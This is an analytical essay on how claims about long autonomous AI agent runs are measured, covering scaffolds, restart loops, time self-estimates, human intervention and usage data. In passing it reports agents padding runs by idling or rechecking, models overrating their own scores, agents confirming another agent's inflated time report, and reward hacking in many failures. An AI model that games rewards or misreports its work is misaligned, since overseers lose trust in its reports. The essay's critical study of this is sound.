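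When builds are long, an agent's running time no longer tracks how much text it writes, as *Timely Machine* (2026) points out for tool calls in general. An agent that compiles a large program 20 times waits 20 hours if each build takes an hour, but only one hour if a faster machine cuts each build to three minutes. The log of the slower run would show a few very long tool calls with little output between them. Such calls are easy to spot because only 1% of the tool calls in SyFI TraceLab's public logs took longer than three minutes.

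An agent can also sleep, by running a command that does nothing for a set time, or poll, by repeatedly checking whether something has changed. Both are sometimes appropriate, such as while a server restarts. But Microsoft found that on tasks that require waiting, agents tend either to check constantly, using up tokens on every page refresh, or to give up after a few attempts. The log shows a sleep command with its length, and polling as the same call repeated with nothing changed in between. A stretch with no tool calls is harder to interpret, because the model may be reasoning.

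Repeated checks are the hardest case to judge. An agent that reruns its tests after finishing may catch a fault, or may just be rechecking correct work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko counted an agent as still working near the end of such a run if its result changed in the last fifth of the run, or if a job the task needed was running then. Anyone with the log and the file history can apply the same rule to a claimed 30-hour run.

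### Instructions to work until a set hour

Users can tell an agent how long to work. *Quick Tip* (Stark, May 2026) describes how the journalist left Claude Code working alone during an errand. Stark told it to check the server's clock after each block of work and, if it was not yet 11:10 a.m., to define another block and continue without asking questions. The run lasted 39 minutes and, according to the agent's own summary, added eight features and more than 100 tests. A later stopping time would probably have produced a longer run, at least until the agent ran out of plans. Such an instruction appears in the user's first message in the log, so a company could disclose it in one line.

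How well agents follow such requests depends heavily on the model. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and told them to work on each for a full N minutes, hours or days. They ran each task three times from scratch, typically quadrupling the requested time with each run, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest request was 60 hours. Only a hidden limit, set at twice the task's longest request, could force an agent to stop.

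| | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | GPT-6 Astra in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Increase in running time when the request was 16 times longer | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

A long run therefore means different things for different models. Astra's running time depends mostly on how long the user asks it to run, while Fable's depends mostly on how long the task takes. At the longest running time requested for each task, Fable stopped early 89% of the time, though on open-ended work such as optimisation its running time rose much more with the time requested. Silas Alberti of Cognition says his Fable 5 agent coded all night after being told to keep going. Fable's tendency to stop early slightly strengthens his account, because an agent with nothing left to do would probably have stopped. But he used an earlier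 version in a different scaffold, and only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours.

Astra's runs that ended on time contained a lot of padding. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of them, excluding simple questions. Near the end, the agent was still working in 11, re-checking earlier work in 24, and had apparently finished and gone idle in 14. Fable also padded its time on one science question with a requested time of 75 seconds. It had its answer after about 20 seconds, then kept checking the clock until the time was up.

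The extra time also usually didn't improve the score. Astra's longest run scored the same as its shortest on 64% of tasks, higher on 23%, and lower on about 13%. Since some scores fell, some of the gains may also be due to chance, especially because each agent tried each task only once per requested time. More than a fifth of the tasks were exam-style questions, where more time could hardly help.

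### A model's own account of its hours

An agent's closing summary often includes a time, which can be wrong. Stark reports that Claude Code would end a session by giving the time as about 7:10 p.m. when it was 6:50, although it could have checked with a single command.

A language model has no clock. Its input may include the date, but not how fast the model runs or how long it has been writing. In theory a model could calculate the elapsed time from the number of tokens it has written, as *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) explains, but the calculation also requires its speed, which a provider can change without any sign of it in the model's input.

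Garikaparthi had models estimate how long 68 short tasks would take, without giving them any timing information. Before starting, GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken about 8 seconds. On longer jobs with tools, its estimates were too short, at 30 seconds for ten-minute runs. Both models are now old, and the largest task set had few steps, so the exact factors matter less than the size of the errors in both directions.

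Newer agents estimate their running time much better when the scaffold lets them see timestamps or durations. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long they had spent on 23 finished tasks. With the session's history in view, their answers were close, because tool results are full of timestamps and durations. After the researchers removed these, the typical error grew to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable 5.1 and Astra. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from exam questions, and without those it fell to factors of 1.7 and 1.4. So a current agent's report may well be right, but that is because it repeats the log, which a reader could check directly. In a run long enough for compaction, the summary may also have dropped the early timestamps.

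Showing agents the time can change their behaviour as well as their estimates. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that negotiating agents closed nearly every deal under a limit on turns, but often did much worse under a limit in seconds unless they saw the time left at each turn.

Estimates made before the work also tend to follow human schedules. Claude Code would plan a phase of "6-8 hours" for Stark and finish it in about 10 minutes, an error of 36 to 48 times. Stark's theory is that models learned how long software takes from books and projects written by people working at human speed. That is plausible, but it can't be the full explanation. In a set of 4,100 short sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, so the model made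 at least some allowance for its own speed, though not enough. In the LessWrong post, which covers 470 sessions on a wider set of 235 tasks, Fable 5's estimates were about 3 times too long and Sol's about 7 times.

The estimates seem to be getting closer. In the later tests, the median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, against median running times of 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Even so, someone who reports that an agent "did eight hours of work" needs to say whether the figure came from a clock or a plan. Asking a second agent to confirm the figure may not help. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes a case from AI Village, a project where several agents work together. One agent reported "80+ minutes" of work after 74 minutes, a second confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third then adopted it.

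### The 19-hour forum run

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is this a world record?*, a user reported that GPT-5.5 had been operating autonomously for 19 hours. The user had gone to sleep and later judged from the finish time that the agent had worked for almost 24 hours. That estimate is wall-clock time at best, since the finish time doesn't show how long the agent spent waiting overnight.

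The user had also divided the project into many "slices", each with its own checks and a saved version of the code, and a screenshot showed slice 700. If all 700 fell within the 19 hours, each took about 98 seconds, but the numbering may well have started earlier, because GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 had already built most of the project's 1.4 million lines. Another participant said this was a lot of turns and a single one would have been more impressive. Someone else mentioned Codex's `/goal` command, which, according to *Loop Engineering*, keeps an agent working across turns until a condition written by the user is true. The first user agreed that this explained the behaviour. A third participant complained that Codex stopped every two minutes to ask something, even when told not to.

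The forum user reported that the agent, when asked how much of the original task was complete, estimated 65–70%. There is little reason to trust that estimate. On ProgramBench, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 overrated their own scores by about 20 points on average, and their self-ratings were only weakly related to how well they did on each task. In a later case, two agents rewriting the PHP programming language rated themselves at around 70% but scored 7% and 14.5% on the hidden tests. The forum user may have a useful program, but the thread includes no test results, and the running time doesn't show how well the program works.

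### What duration can still show

Staying coherent over many dependent steps is hard, and any run that manages it takes a while. *Long-running Agents* distinguishes this ability, which includes recovering from a wrong turn ten steps back, from simply running for hours or days. Running time is a better measure of the ability when speed, task and stopping rule are fixed. Suppose two versions of a model get the same job on the same machine and are told to stop only when the tests pass. One starts undoing its own work after two hours, while the other makes steady repairs and finishes after nine. The extra seven hours are evidence that the second version is better. A third version that finished in three hours would be better still, so even here a longer time counts in a model's favour only if the alternative was to fail.

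Large-scale evidence also suggests that more time helps on average. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) analysed about 38,000 hours of agent work on 134 tasks. Average performance followed an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of working time, with a mean R² of 0.998, where 1 is an exact fit. This is compatible with the many unchanged scores in *AgentTime*, because a smooth average can include plenty of tasks on which extra time makes no difference. On one desktop task in *AgentTime*, however, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

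## What the scaffold contributes

A run can last for days even if its model never works for more than an hour at a stretch, because the scaffold can restart the model each time it stops. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, writes that a model given a long and complex problem may solve part of it, but eventually stops to ask a question, report its status or request clarification. Carlini put the model in a loop so that the work would continue without an operator at the keyboard.

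### The restart loop

A loop of this kind needs only a few lines:

```
while the tests fail:
    start a new model session on the project's files
    give it the task description
    wait until it stops
    save its changes
    run the tests
```

Suppose each session lasts 40 minutes and the tests first pass after the 90th session. The run takes 60 hours, not counting testing time, and all 60 are unattended if nobody intervenes. But no session lasts longer than 40 minutes, and the model stops with the job unfinished in 89 of the 90.

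The `while` line is the continue-or-stop rule, which varies widely between scaffolds. Carlini's loop had no stopping condition, though it ended once when Claude accidentally ran a command that killed both the loop and itself. *Harness-of-Harness* (Yan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that works on top of ordinary ones such as Codex and repeats its cycle a fixed number of times. The automated research scaffold in *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) stops after using a set number of tokens.

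The scaffold in *TheBotCompany* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each stage of a project a budget of work cycles and halves it whenever the result fails a check. A stage that began with eight cycles gets four for its first repair, then two, then one. After that, the planning agent has to set a new goal, whereas Carlini's loop, with the same model, would keep running on the same stubborn bug.

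### Memory outside the model

Unlike compaction, a restart loop doesn't keep even a summary of the conversation, so whatever the next session needs has to be on disk. Carlini told the agents to keep extensive progress files, because each new session began in a fresh container (an isolated software environment) and the agent first had to work out the state of the project. In TheBotCompany, the scaffold inserts each agent's notes file into its context at every start, and a database holds the tasks, comments and reports.

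Notes can lose an important detail, just as a summary can. In a TheBotCompany project to build a program that turns LaTeX documents into PDFs, the planner had recorded that a certain layout fix made paragraphs worse. It then tried the fix on section headings, which the note didn't mention. Similarity to the reference output fell from 97.88% to 97.51%, and the agents reversed the change. Three stages later, the planner proposed the same kind of fix with a different line height, and similarity fell again.

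A version history lets a later session undo a change that broke working code, and it shows how often agents make such changes. In the longest run that Yan and colleagues report, GPT-5.6 Sol built a shooting game over 70 cycles, and people intervened only to restore network or API access. The agents recorded 81 issues and closed 65 of them, and 17 had to be reopened at some point because a later change broke the repaired behaviour.

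Whether a restarted model gets a fresh conversation or its old one may matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which agents tried to speed up a program for a graphics chip using CORAL, a research scaffold that resumes each agent's conversation after a restart. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the run continued to a billion. In 98% of its final 1,500 sessions, the agents made no tool calls. They had concluded that their solutions were optimal, and every restart returned them to the conversation where they had decided this.

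The scaffold that Zhang and colleagues propose starts every session with an empty conversation. It stores the candidate programs and their measured scores, and selects what each agent sees from these. Their ablations (runs with one feature removed) changed what the agents saw but never let them keep a conversation between sessions, so the benefit of starting with an empty one is plausible but untested.

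Keeping the files has a clearer benefit. When Yan and colleagues made their agents rebuild a game from an empty folder in each of three cycles, the average score fell from 71.5 to 63.7 out of 100, and token use rose from 8.4 million to 11.1 million per task.

### Planners, workers and testers

A scaffold can also give the same model several jobs. In Harness-of-Harness, each cycle has three:

1. A planner reads the specification and the latest test report, and chooses a small addition or repair.
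2. A developer makes the change and tests it along the way. No other agent may edit the program.
3. A tester examines a copy that it can't alter, and its report goes back to the planner.

TheBotCompany divides work similarly among permanent managers for planning, building and checking, which create temporary workers as needed. The checking manager can send work back, which is useful mainly where the goal is a matter of degree. It rejected 18.6% of the results it reviewed in the LaTeX project and 5.3% in a simulator with a target for timing accuracy, but none in two projects with exact automatic tests. Each rejection makes a run longer, sometimes for good reason. In the LaTeX project, 27 of the 95 stages went to repairs.

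TheBotCompany's workers take turns, and the user sets a spending limit for each rolling 24-hour period. As spending nears the limit, the scaffold adds pauses between agents. When spending reaches the limit, the scaffold waits until the budget refills. A user with a small budget could therefore report a longer run than a user with a large one for the same work.

Parallel workers have the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues gave their scaffold a billion tokens to speed up a small program on a simulated chip, and varied the number of workers:

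| Workers | Elapsed hours | Clock cycles of the best program (fewer is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1,109 |
| 3 | 39.0 | 1,112 |
| 7 | 18.3 | 1,113 |
| 15 | 14.8 | 1,107 |

The runs in every row used the same model and token budget and reached nearly the same result. Choosing one worker would therefore give a more impressive duration, four days, without a meaningfully better result. On four larger programming tasks, the best number of workers varied from task to task, so adding workers for speed can sometimes worsen the result.

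Parallel agents also need a way to avoid doing the same job. In a CORAL run, one agent posted a note claiming a feature, but nothing enforced the claim, and a second agent wrote the same feature too. In Carlini's scaffold, an agent locked a job by adding a file to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same job, the version-control system Git made the later one choose another.

### Two weeks on a C compiler

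Carlini's project combined most of these parts. Sixteen agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked on a C compiler, a program that turns C code into processor instructions. Each agent ran in its own restart loop and merged its changes into a shared copy of the code. No agent planned the work, so each usually picked the next most obvious problem. A few had standing roles, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation.

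The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a cost of just under $20,000. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines. At 70 tokens a second, writing 140 million tokens takes about 556 hours, or 35 hours per agent, which is about a tenth of the two weeks. If a line averages 11 tokens, the agents wrote roughly 127 tokens for every token in the final program.

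The agents wrote an average of 70,000 tokens per session, which takes about 17 minutes to generate. Even if all 16 agents ran day and night, sessions averaged no more than about 2.7 hours. The two-week project therefore shows that many short sessions can produce a large program, but it is no evidence that Opus 4.6 could hold one train of thought for two weeks.

The input figure probably leaves out text read from the cache. At the list prices for slightly later Opus models ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens), the stated tokens would cost $13,500. Cached input could account for much of the remaining $6,500 or so.

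Carlini put most of the effort into the agents' environment. The work began with a specification for a compiler that had no outside dependencies and could build the Linux kernel. The specification also settled a few points of internal design. Carlini then collected good compiler tests and wrote checking programs and build scripts for open-source software. The test program printed only a few lines at a time to avoid filling the context window. It also had a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, because Claude would otherwise spend hours testing instead of making progress.

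Carlini added some of the most important parts of the scaffold later, in response to problems. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini wrote a new test program that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with Claude's compiler, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added an automatic check on every change. The agents worked "without active human intervention" from hour to hour, but Carlini was redesigning the scaffold during the two weeks.

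The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor, as well as the database programs SQLite and Redis and the game Doom. It passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Its limits are also considerable:

- It can't produce compact enough code for the 16-bit stage in which an x86 computer starts Linux, and hands that part to GCC.
- Its assembler and linker, which perform the last steps of building a program, were still faulty, so the demonstration used GCC's.
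- It fails on some projects, so it can't simply replace an ordinary compiler.
- With every optimisation switched on, its output is less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation off.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these and mostly failed. Still, the compiler can build Linux, so Jason Gorman's verdict that it didn't work seems too harsh. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the Clang compiler and the Swift language, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

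The model mattered too. Carlini had given the same project to the whole Claude 4 series. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real-world project. The scaffold may also have improved between these attempts, but better scripts alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

### Measuring the scaffold's share

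To isolate the scaffold's contribution, a test has to hold the model fixed and give each scaffold the same resources. The test behind the headline result for Harness-of-Harness met only the first condition. Yan and colleagues tried it with three pairs of model and ordinary scaffold: GPT-5.5 in Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode and MiniMax-M3 in Pi. The tasks were 45 games to build, 15 large projects from the FrontierSWE benchmark, and the program-reconstruction tasks of ProgramBench. After three cycles, results were on average 52% better than those of the ordinary scaffold, which had made only one pass.

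A further test on the 45 games, with GPT-5.5 in Codex, is fairer. After each ordinary pass, the researchers simply prompted the agent to carry on:

| Development passes | Ordinary Codex: score and tokens | Harness-of-Harness: score and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6, 2.6 million | 59.7, 2.9 million |
| 2 | 55.0, 4.6 million | 64.8, 5.7 million |
| 3 | 58.2, 6.3 million | 71.5, 8.4 million |

Three full cycles of Harness-of-Harness scored 22 points higher than a single ordinary pass. About nine of those points came from repetition alone. The other 13 came with the scaffold, which also used a third more tokens than three ordinary passes. The extra tokens can't fully explain the gain, because one cycle of Harness-of-Harness scored higher than three ordinary passes on less than half the tokens. The tester hadn't yet reported anything in that first cycle, so the early advantage must come from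 the plan and the developer's instructions.

*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a general method for scaffolds that a model has improved automatically. If *S* is the score:

*Gain from extra computation = S(old scaffold with the new one's budget) − S(old scaffold)*

*Gain from overfitting = S(new scaffold) − S(new scaffold with its shortcuts disabled)*

Overfitting here means using tricks that help on the benchmark but on little else. The part of the total gain that remains after subtracting these two is more likely to be real improvement. The correction matters for results such as those in *HarnessX* (2026), where a model rewrote other models' scaffolds and raised success in 14 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 14.5 percentage points on average. The weakest model gained the most on every benchmark. In one combination, success peaked at 63.6%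 after three rounds of rewriting and then fell to 50.9% by the fifth, so much of a reported gain can depend on which round is chosen.

Zhang and colleagues gave every scaffold the same token budget from the start. On the simulated-chip task, they ran their own scaffold and three existing ones three times each, using GPT-5.5 in Codex and a billion tokens per run. SwarmResearch, the existing scaffold with the best average result, needed 986.3 million tokens to reach its final average of about 1,276 cycles. The new scaffold reached the same level after 67.9 million, 14.5 times fewer. Its worst run, at 1,122 cycles, beat the best of the nine runs with existing scaffolds, at 1,191.

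The 14.5 figure is near the top of the range. A late improvement by SwarmResearch would inflate it, because the comparison starts from the point where that scaffold reached its final result. On four FrontierSWE tasks, the new scaffold saved between 10% and 62% of the tokens, with a single run per method. On one graphics-chip task, EvoX, an existing scaffold, reached the target with less than a third of the tokens but ended with a lower score. The results also depend on the cut-off. A quarter of the way through the budget, the new scaffold was behind on all four FrontierSWE tasks.

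The evidence from TheBotCompany is weaker. It averaged 53.2 out of 80 on five hard programming problems, against 43.6 for Claude Code, with both using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and again with single runs. The whole difference comes from one problem, on which TheBotCompany scored 48 and Claude Code scored zero. Both averaged 54.5 on the other four. TheBotCompany also produced 1.65 times as many output tokens per attempt.

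Its two longest runs were its worst relative to Claude Code, a simpler scaffold. One lasted 7.5 days and scored 61.4 against Claude Code's 68.2. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the agents used about 120 of its late cycles on a bug they couldn't fix. The other lasted 9.1 days and scored 62.9 against 80, on a problem that had a compact solution. Reporting only that the system coded autonomously for nine days would be accurate but would leave out the
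 simpler scaffold's higher score.

### Model, scaffold or pair

The same model can also behave very differently in two ordinary scaffolds. In SWE-Marathon, with 100 runs for each combination, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per run in Terminus 2, a plain open-source scaffold, and 4.8 million in Codex, or 12 times as many. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code, or five times as many. Desai and colleagues conclude that token use is a property of the model and scaffold together, and that a figure for the model alone hides most of the variation.

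The comparison is imperfect, partly because GPT-5.5 had a context window of 400,000 tokens in Codex and a million in Terminus 2, although a smaller window should, if anything, reduce the text the model rereads at each step. Reward hacking may explain some of the gap, since it usually took far fewer tokens than honest work. Among the failures that Desai and colleagues examined closely, 57% of GPT-5.5's in Terminus 2 involved reward hacking, compared with 24% in Codex.

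The scaffold seems to matter less for success rates, at least on shorter tasks. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, and Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of about two points. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which covers another set of software tasks, found that GPT models always did better in Codex than in Terminus 2, but the gap was 25% for GPT-5 and only 4% for the later GPT-5.4. The scaffold may have less effect on whether newer models succeed, while still strongly affecting how long they run.

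One interpretation is that endurance is a property of the model and scaffold together. A model can't run a single test without a scaffold, so it has no natural running time. Companies also develop and sell the two together, and anyone who buys Claude Code gets both. *HarnessForge* (2026) supports this view in a different setting. Its method alternates between improving a scaffold and training the model that works in it, and pairs from the same round did substantially better than pairs from different rounds. On this interpretation, the scaffold is part of the product, and its contribution to endurance is legitimate.

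Others object that announcements seldom describe the model and scaffold as a pair. They usually name only the model, so a developer who rents it to use in another scaffold will expect it to run for just as long. If the long run depended on a restart loop, the announcement credited the model with something the scaffold did. The developer will be disappointed, and a rival could match the record by copying a few lines of code.

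Both sides could accept the sentence "this model in this scaffold ran for 30 hours". They disagree about whether leaving out the scaffold is harmless, and an experiment can settle that for any particular claim. Take two models and two scaffolds, run all four combinations several times on the same tasks with the same token budget, and record how long each one keeps making progress. These invented figures, in hours, show three possible outcomes:

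| What matters | Model 1 in A | Model 1 in B | Model 2 in A | Model 2 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 30 | 28 | 8 | 6 |
| The scaffold | 30 | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| The pairing | 30 | 8 | 6 | 28 |

In every row, model 1 lasts 30 hours in scaffold A, which is all an announcement would report. The effect of the pairing is the difference that the scaffold makes to model 1 minus the difference it makes to model 2. This is zero in the top row (2 − 2) and the middle row (22 − 22), but 44 hours in the bottom row (22 − (−22)). An announcement that names only the model would be fair in the top row but misleading in the other two.

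The Terminal-Bench scores above fill only part of such a grid. GPT-5.5 scored 5.2 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and Fable 5 scored 2.7 points higher in Claude Code. Codex might be the better scaffold for any model, or it might just suit GPT-5.5. Finding out would require testing GPT-5.5 in Claude Code and Fable 5 in Codex as well.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko made one of these swaps for running time when they ran Fable 5.1 in Codex. Completing the test would also require running GPT-5.5 in Claude Code.

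## Whether people stepped in, and what usage logs show

The person who starts an agent also affects how long it runs. One developer might spend a day writing tests and then leave the agent to work over the weekend, while another might type a vague request and answer the agent's questions every twenty minutes. Both could have a finished program after 30 hours and might call the run autonomous.

### Six kinds of human help

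People can help an agent before, during or after a run. Only help during the run counts as an intervention, so the result of an unattended run can still depend heavily on human help before or after it.

| Kind of help | What the person adds | Do claims of autonomy usually mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the specification and tests | A definition of "finished" and a way to check progress | Rarely |
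| Approving actions | Permission, and a veto over bad ideas | Rarely |
| Answering questions | Decisions, missing facts, passwords | Rarely |
| Correcting course | Their own judgement of the work so far | Sometimes, as "guidance" or "oversight" |
| Restarting after a failure | A working connection, or a better place to resume | Rarely |
| Choosing the best of several runs | Protection against bad luck | Almost never |

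In well-documented runs, people often spent most of their effort on preparation. Carlini wrote tests and build scripts for the C compiler, and the developer behind the 42-hour Codex run spent about a day on specifications. Writing tests that show when a program is finished requires knowing in detail what it should do, and in many projects working that out is a large part of the job.

An approval usually gives the agent very little information. But someone who approves 39 commands and refuses the 40th has corrected the run, even if the log lists all 40 as permission requests.

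Questions and corrections carry more information. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its agents, the company had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions in Claude Code by their causes. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
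| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Someone planning an unattended run can prevent some of these stops by writing a clear request and supplying the credentials. The most common stop, to ask which approach to take, is harder to prevent because nobody can list every such choice in advance. An agent told never to ask has to make those choices itself, and a bad choice early in the run may spoil many hours of later work.

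Restarts also vary a lot. In the 70-cycle game project that Yan and colleagues describe, people only restored network or API access, which gave the agents no information about the game. By contrast, a developer who goes back to yesterday's version and tells the agent to try another method has judged the work to be wrong. Even a tiny fix can matter, since an agent can do nearly all of a job and then fail on something trivial.

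A company can pick a successful run to announce without stepping in during any run. If one run in ten succeeds, a company that tries 20 has an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). The announcements leave out the number of attempts.

### Rakuten's seven hours and Bun's eleven days

Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had run "independently" for 7 hours at Rakuten. According to a customer story on Anthropic's website, Kenta Naruse, a machine-learning engineer at Rakuten, asked Claude Code to implement a method for extracting a model's internal activations in vLLM, a large open-source program for running language models. Naruse reports writing no code during the seven hours but giving occasional guidance.

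The announcement calls the job a refactor and the customer story describes a new feature, so these could be two different runs, but they are probably the same one because the company, duration and open-source setting all match. If so, a person guided the agent during the earliest of the well-known long runs. Neither account includes the messages, so readers can't tell whether they said little more than "keep going" or included corrections such as "that array has the wrong shape," which might have saved the agent hours. Guidance once an hour would also mean that the run was seven turns of about an hour each, not a single seven-hour turn.

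In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner is more open about supervision. He moved Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. The original had about 535,000 lines, and reading that much code in 11 days would mean covering about 50 lines a minute for 16 hours a day. Nobody can review code properly at that speed, so the supervision must have been mostly something other than reading every line, such as setting rules and dealing with failures.

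A port also starts with an unusually complete specification, because the old program shows what the new one should do. The eleven days are therefore good evidence of how much code one person can port with agents when the target is clear. They don't show much about how long Claude worked between the engineer's inputs, and Sumner doesn't suggest they do.

### How Anthropic timed Claude Code

Companies that run coding agents can count how often people step in, which individual stories can't show. In the February 2026 study, Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it stopped because it had finished, it had asked a question or the user had interrupted it. Approving an action doesn't end a turn, so a long turn may well include approvals.

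The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the preceding months. Only the very longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, and Anthropic gives the current figure as about 42 minutes.

These numbers don't contradict the 30 hours that Anthropic had reported for Sonnet 4.5 in September, though they are much smaller. Among a million turns, a thousand are longer than the 99.9th percentile, and some of those could last for days. The data show only that such long runs were very rare in ordinary interactive use.

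Anthropic found that running time rose smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. It concludes that better models can't be the only cause, and suggests that experienced users were also trusting the tool more and giving it more ambitious work while the product improved. In its view, models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". This is plausible, but a smooth curve is fairly weak evidence for it. Users may need weeks to find out what a new model can do, so even a sudden jump in ability could produce a gradual rise in running time.

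In Anthropic's internal sessions, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that interventions fell because people had stopped paying attention. But Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded, and Anthropic's staff know the tool unusually well. The average also doesn't show whether people were approving Claude's work or rescuing a failing task.

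As people gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to change how they step in more than they stop stepping in. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar progression, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%. Beginners check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent go ahead and stop it when something looks wrong. A developer who has turned off all approvals may therefore correct the agent more often than a beginner does.

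Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People who want a long unattended run usually have a complex task in mind, and the agent is most likely to stop and ask questions on those tasks.

Outside Claude Code, Anthropic could study only individual tool calls by its customers' agents. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Some customers may review the work later in ways Anthropic can't observe.

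A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It builds on the earlier work on autonomy but focuses mainly on whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. It reports that people used Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. Together with the earlier figures, this suggests that the tool can take up half of someone's working week even though most turns last less than a minute.

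### The same tool through another company's data

Jellyfish, a company that measures the work of software teams, published *AI Agent Autonomy*, which combines Claude Code activity records with information from GitHub. It reports a median length of 1 minute, a 99th percentile of 27 minutes and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The article calls these session lengths in one place and turn lengths in others, but they fit its definition of a turn.

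The medians agree better than they seem to. Jellyfish counts time in whole minutes and adds one, so it would report a ten-second turn as one minute, and a median of 45 seconds as one minute too.

Jellyfish's and Anthropic's figures differ at the top by about a factor of two, for several possible reasons. Jellyfish's data run into late April 2026 and include newer models. Its users work at companies that track their engineering, whereas Anthropic's study also covers hobbyists. Jellyfish's time measurements include idle gaps. Its records don't directly show whether a person or a script started the agent, so the data may include some scripted runs.

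Unlike Anthropic, Jellyfish found a visible effect from a new model. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 held at around 70 to 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it rose to over 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90, within Opus 4.6's range. The spike could reflect greater ability, but a small group of early users could easily have produced it, since the first people to try a new model often have the most ambitious tasks.

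Some of the longest runs involved hardly any work. In a small sample, Jellyfish found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another that ran a scheduled check every ten minutes without producing any output. Work on login and permission systems had the lowest share of idle time, so long runs there were more often active development.

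Jellyfish also sorted turns by supervision, the share of the time in which a person was actively involved. Of the longest 0.1% of turns, 83% were in the lowest band, with a person active for no more than 30% of the time. Only 9% of the shortest 90% of turns were in that band. The difference is partly arithmetic, because half a minute of typing is half of a one-minute turn but only about 0.5% of a 94-minute one. A person could spend 28 minutes of those 94 guiding the agent, and the turn would still be in the lowest band. The measure also fits poorly with a definition under which human input ends a turn, and Jellyfish acknowledges that it can't tell an interruption from a user adding context.

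The longest 0.1% of turns averaged 0.404 commits (saved sets of code changes), about 20 times the average for the shortest 90%. The article concludes that long-running agents are more productive, but these turns also lasted far longer, so the gain per minute is much smaller and may not exist. That average also means that at least about six in ten of the longest turns produced no commit that Jellyfish could link to them.

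Long turns with little supervision added a net average of about 11,800 lines, slightly more than the chat application that Sonnet 4.5 reportedly wrote in 30 hours. A few turns that added huge files could account for much of this average. Long turns with high supervision added only about 1,000 lines, and Jellyfish is rightly unsure what explains the difference. People may step in when the work is going badly, or the jobs that need a person may need less code.

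### Adding up a day of Codex

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses OpenAI's data to add up the hours of all the Codex turns each user started in a day. All but two of the team work at OpenAI, and those two contributed as paid contractors. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of turns. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day.

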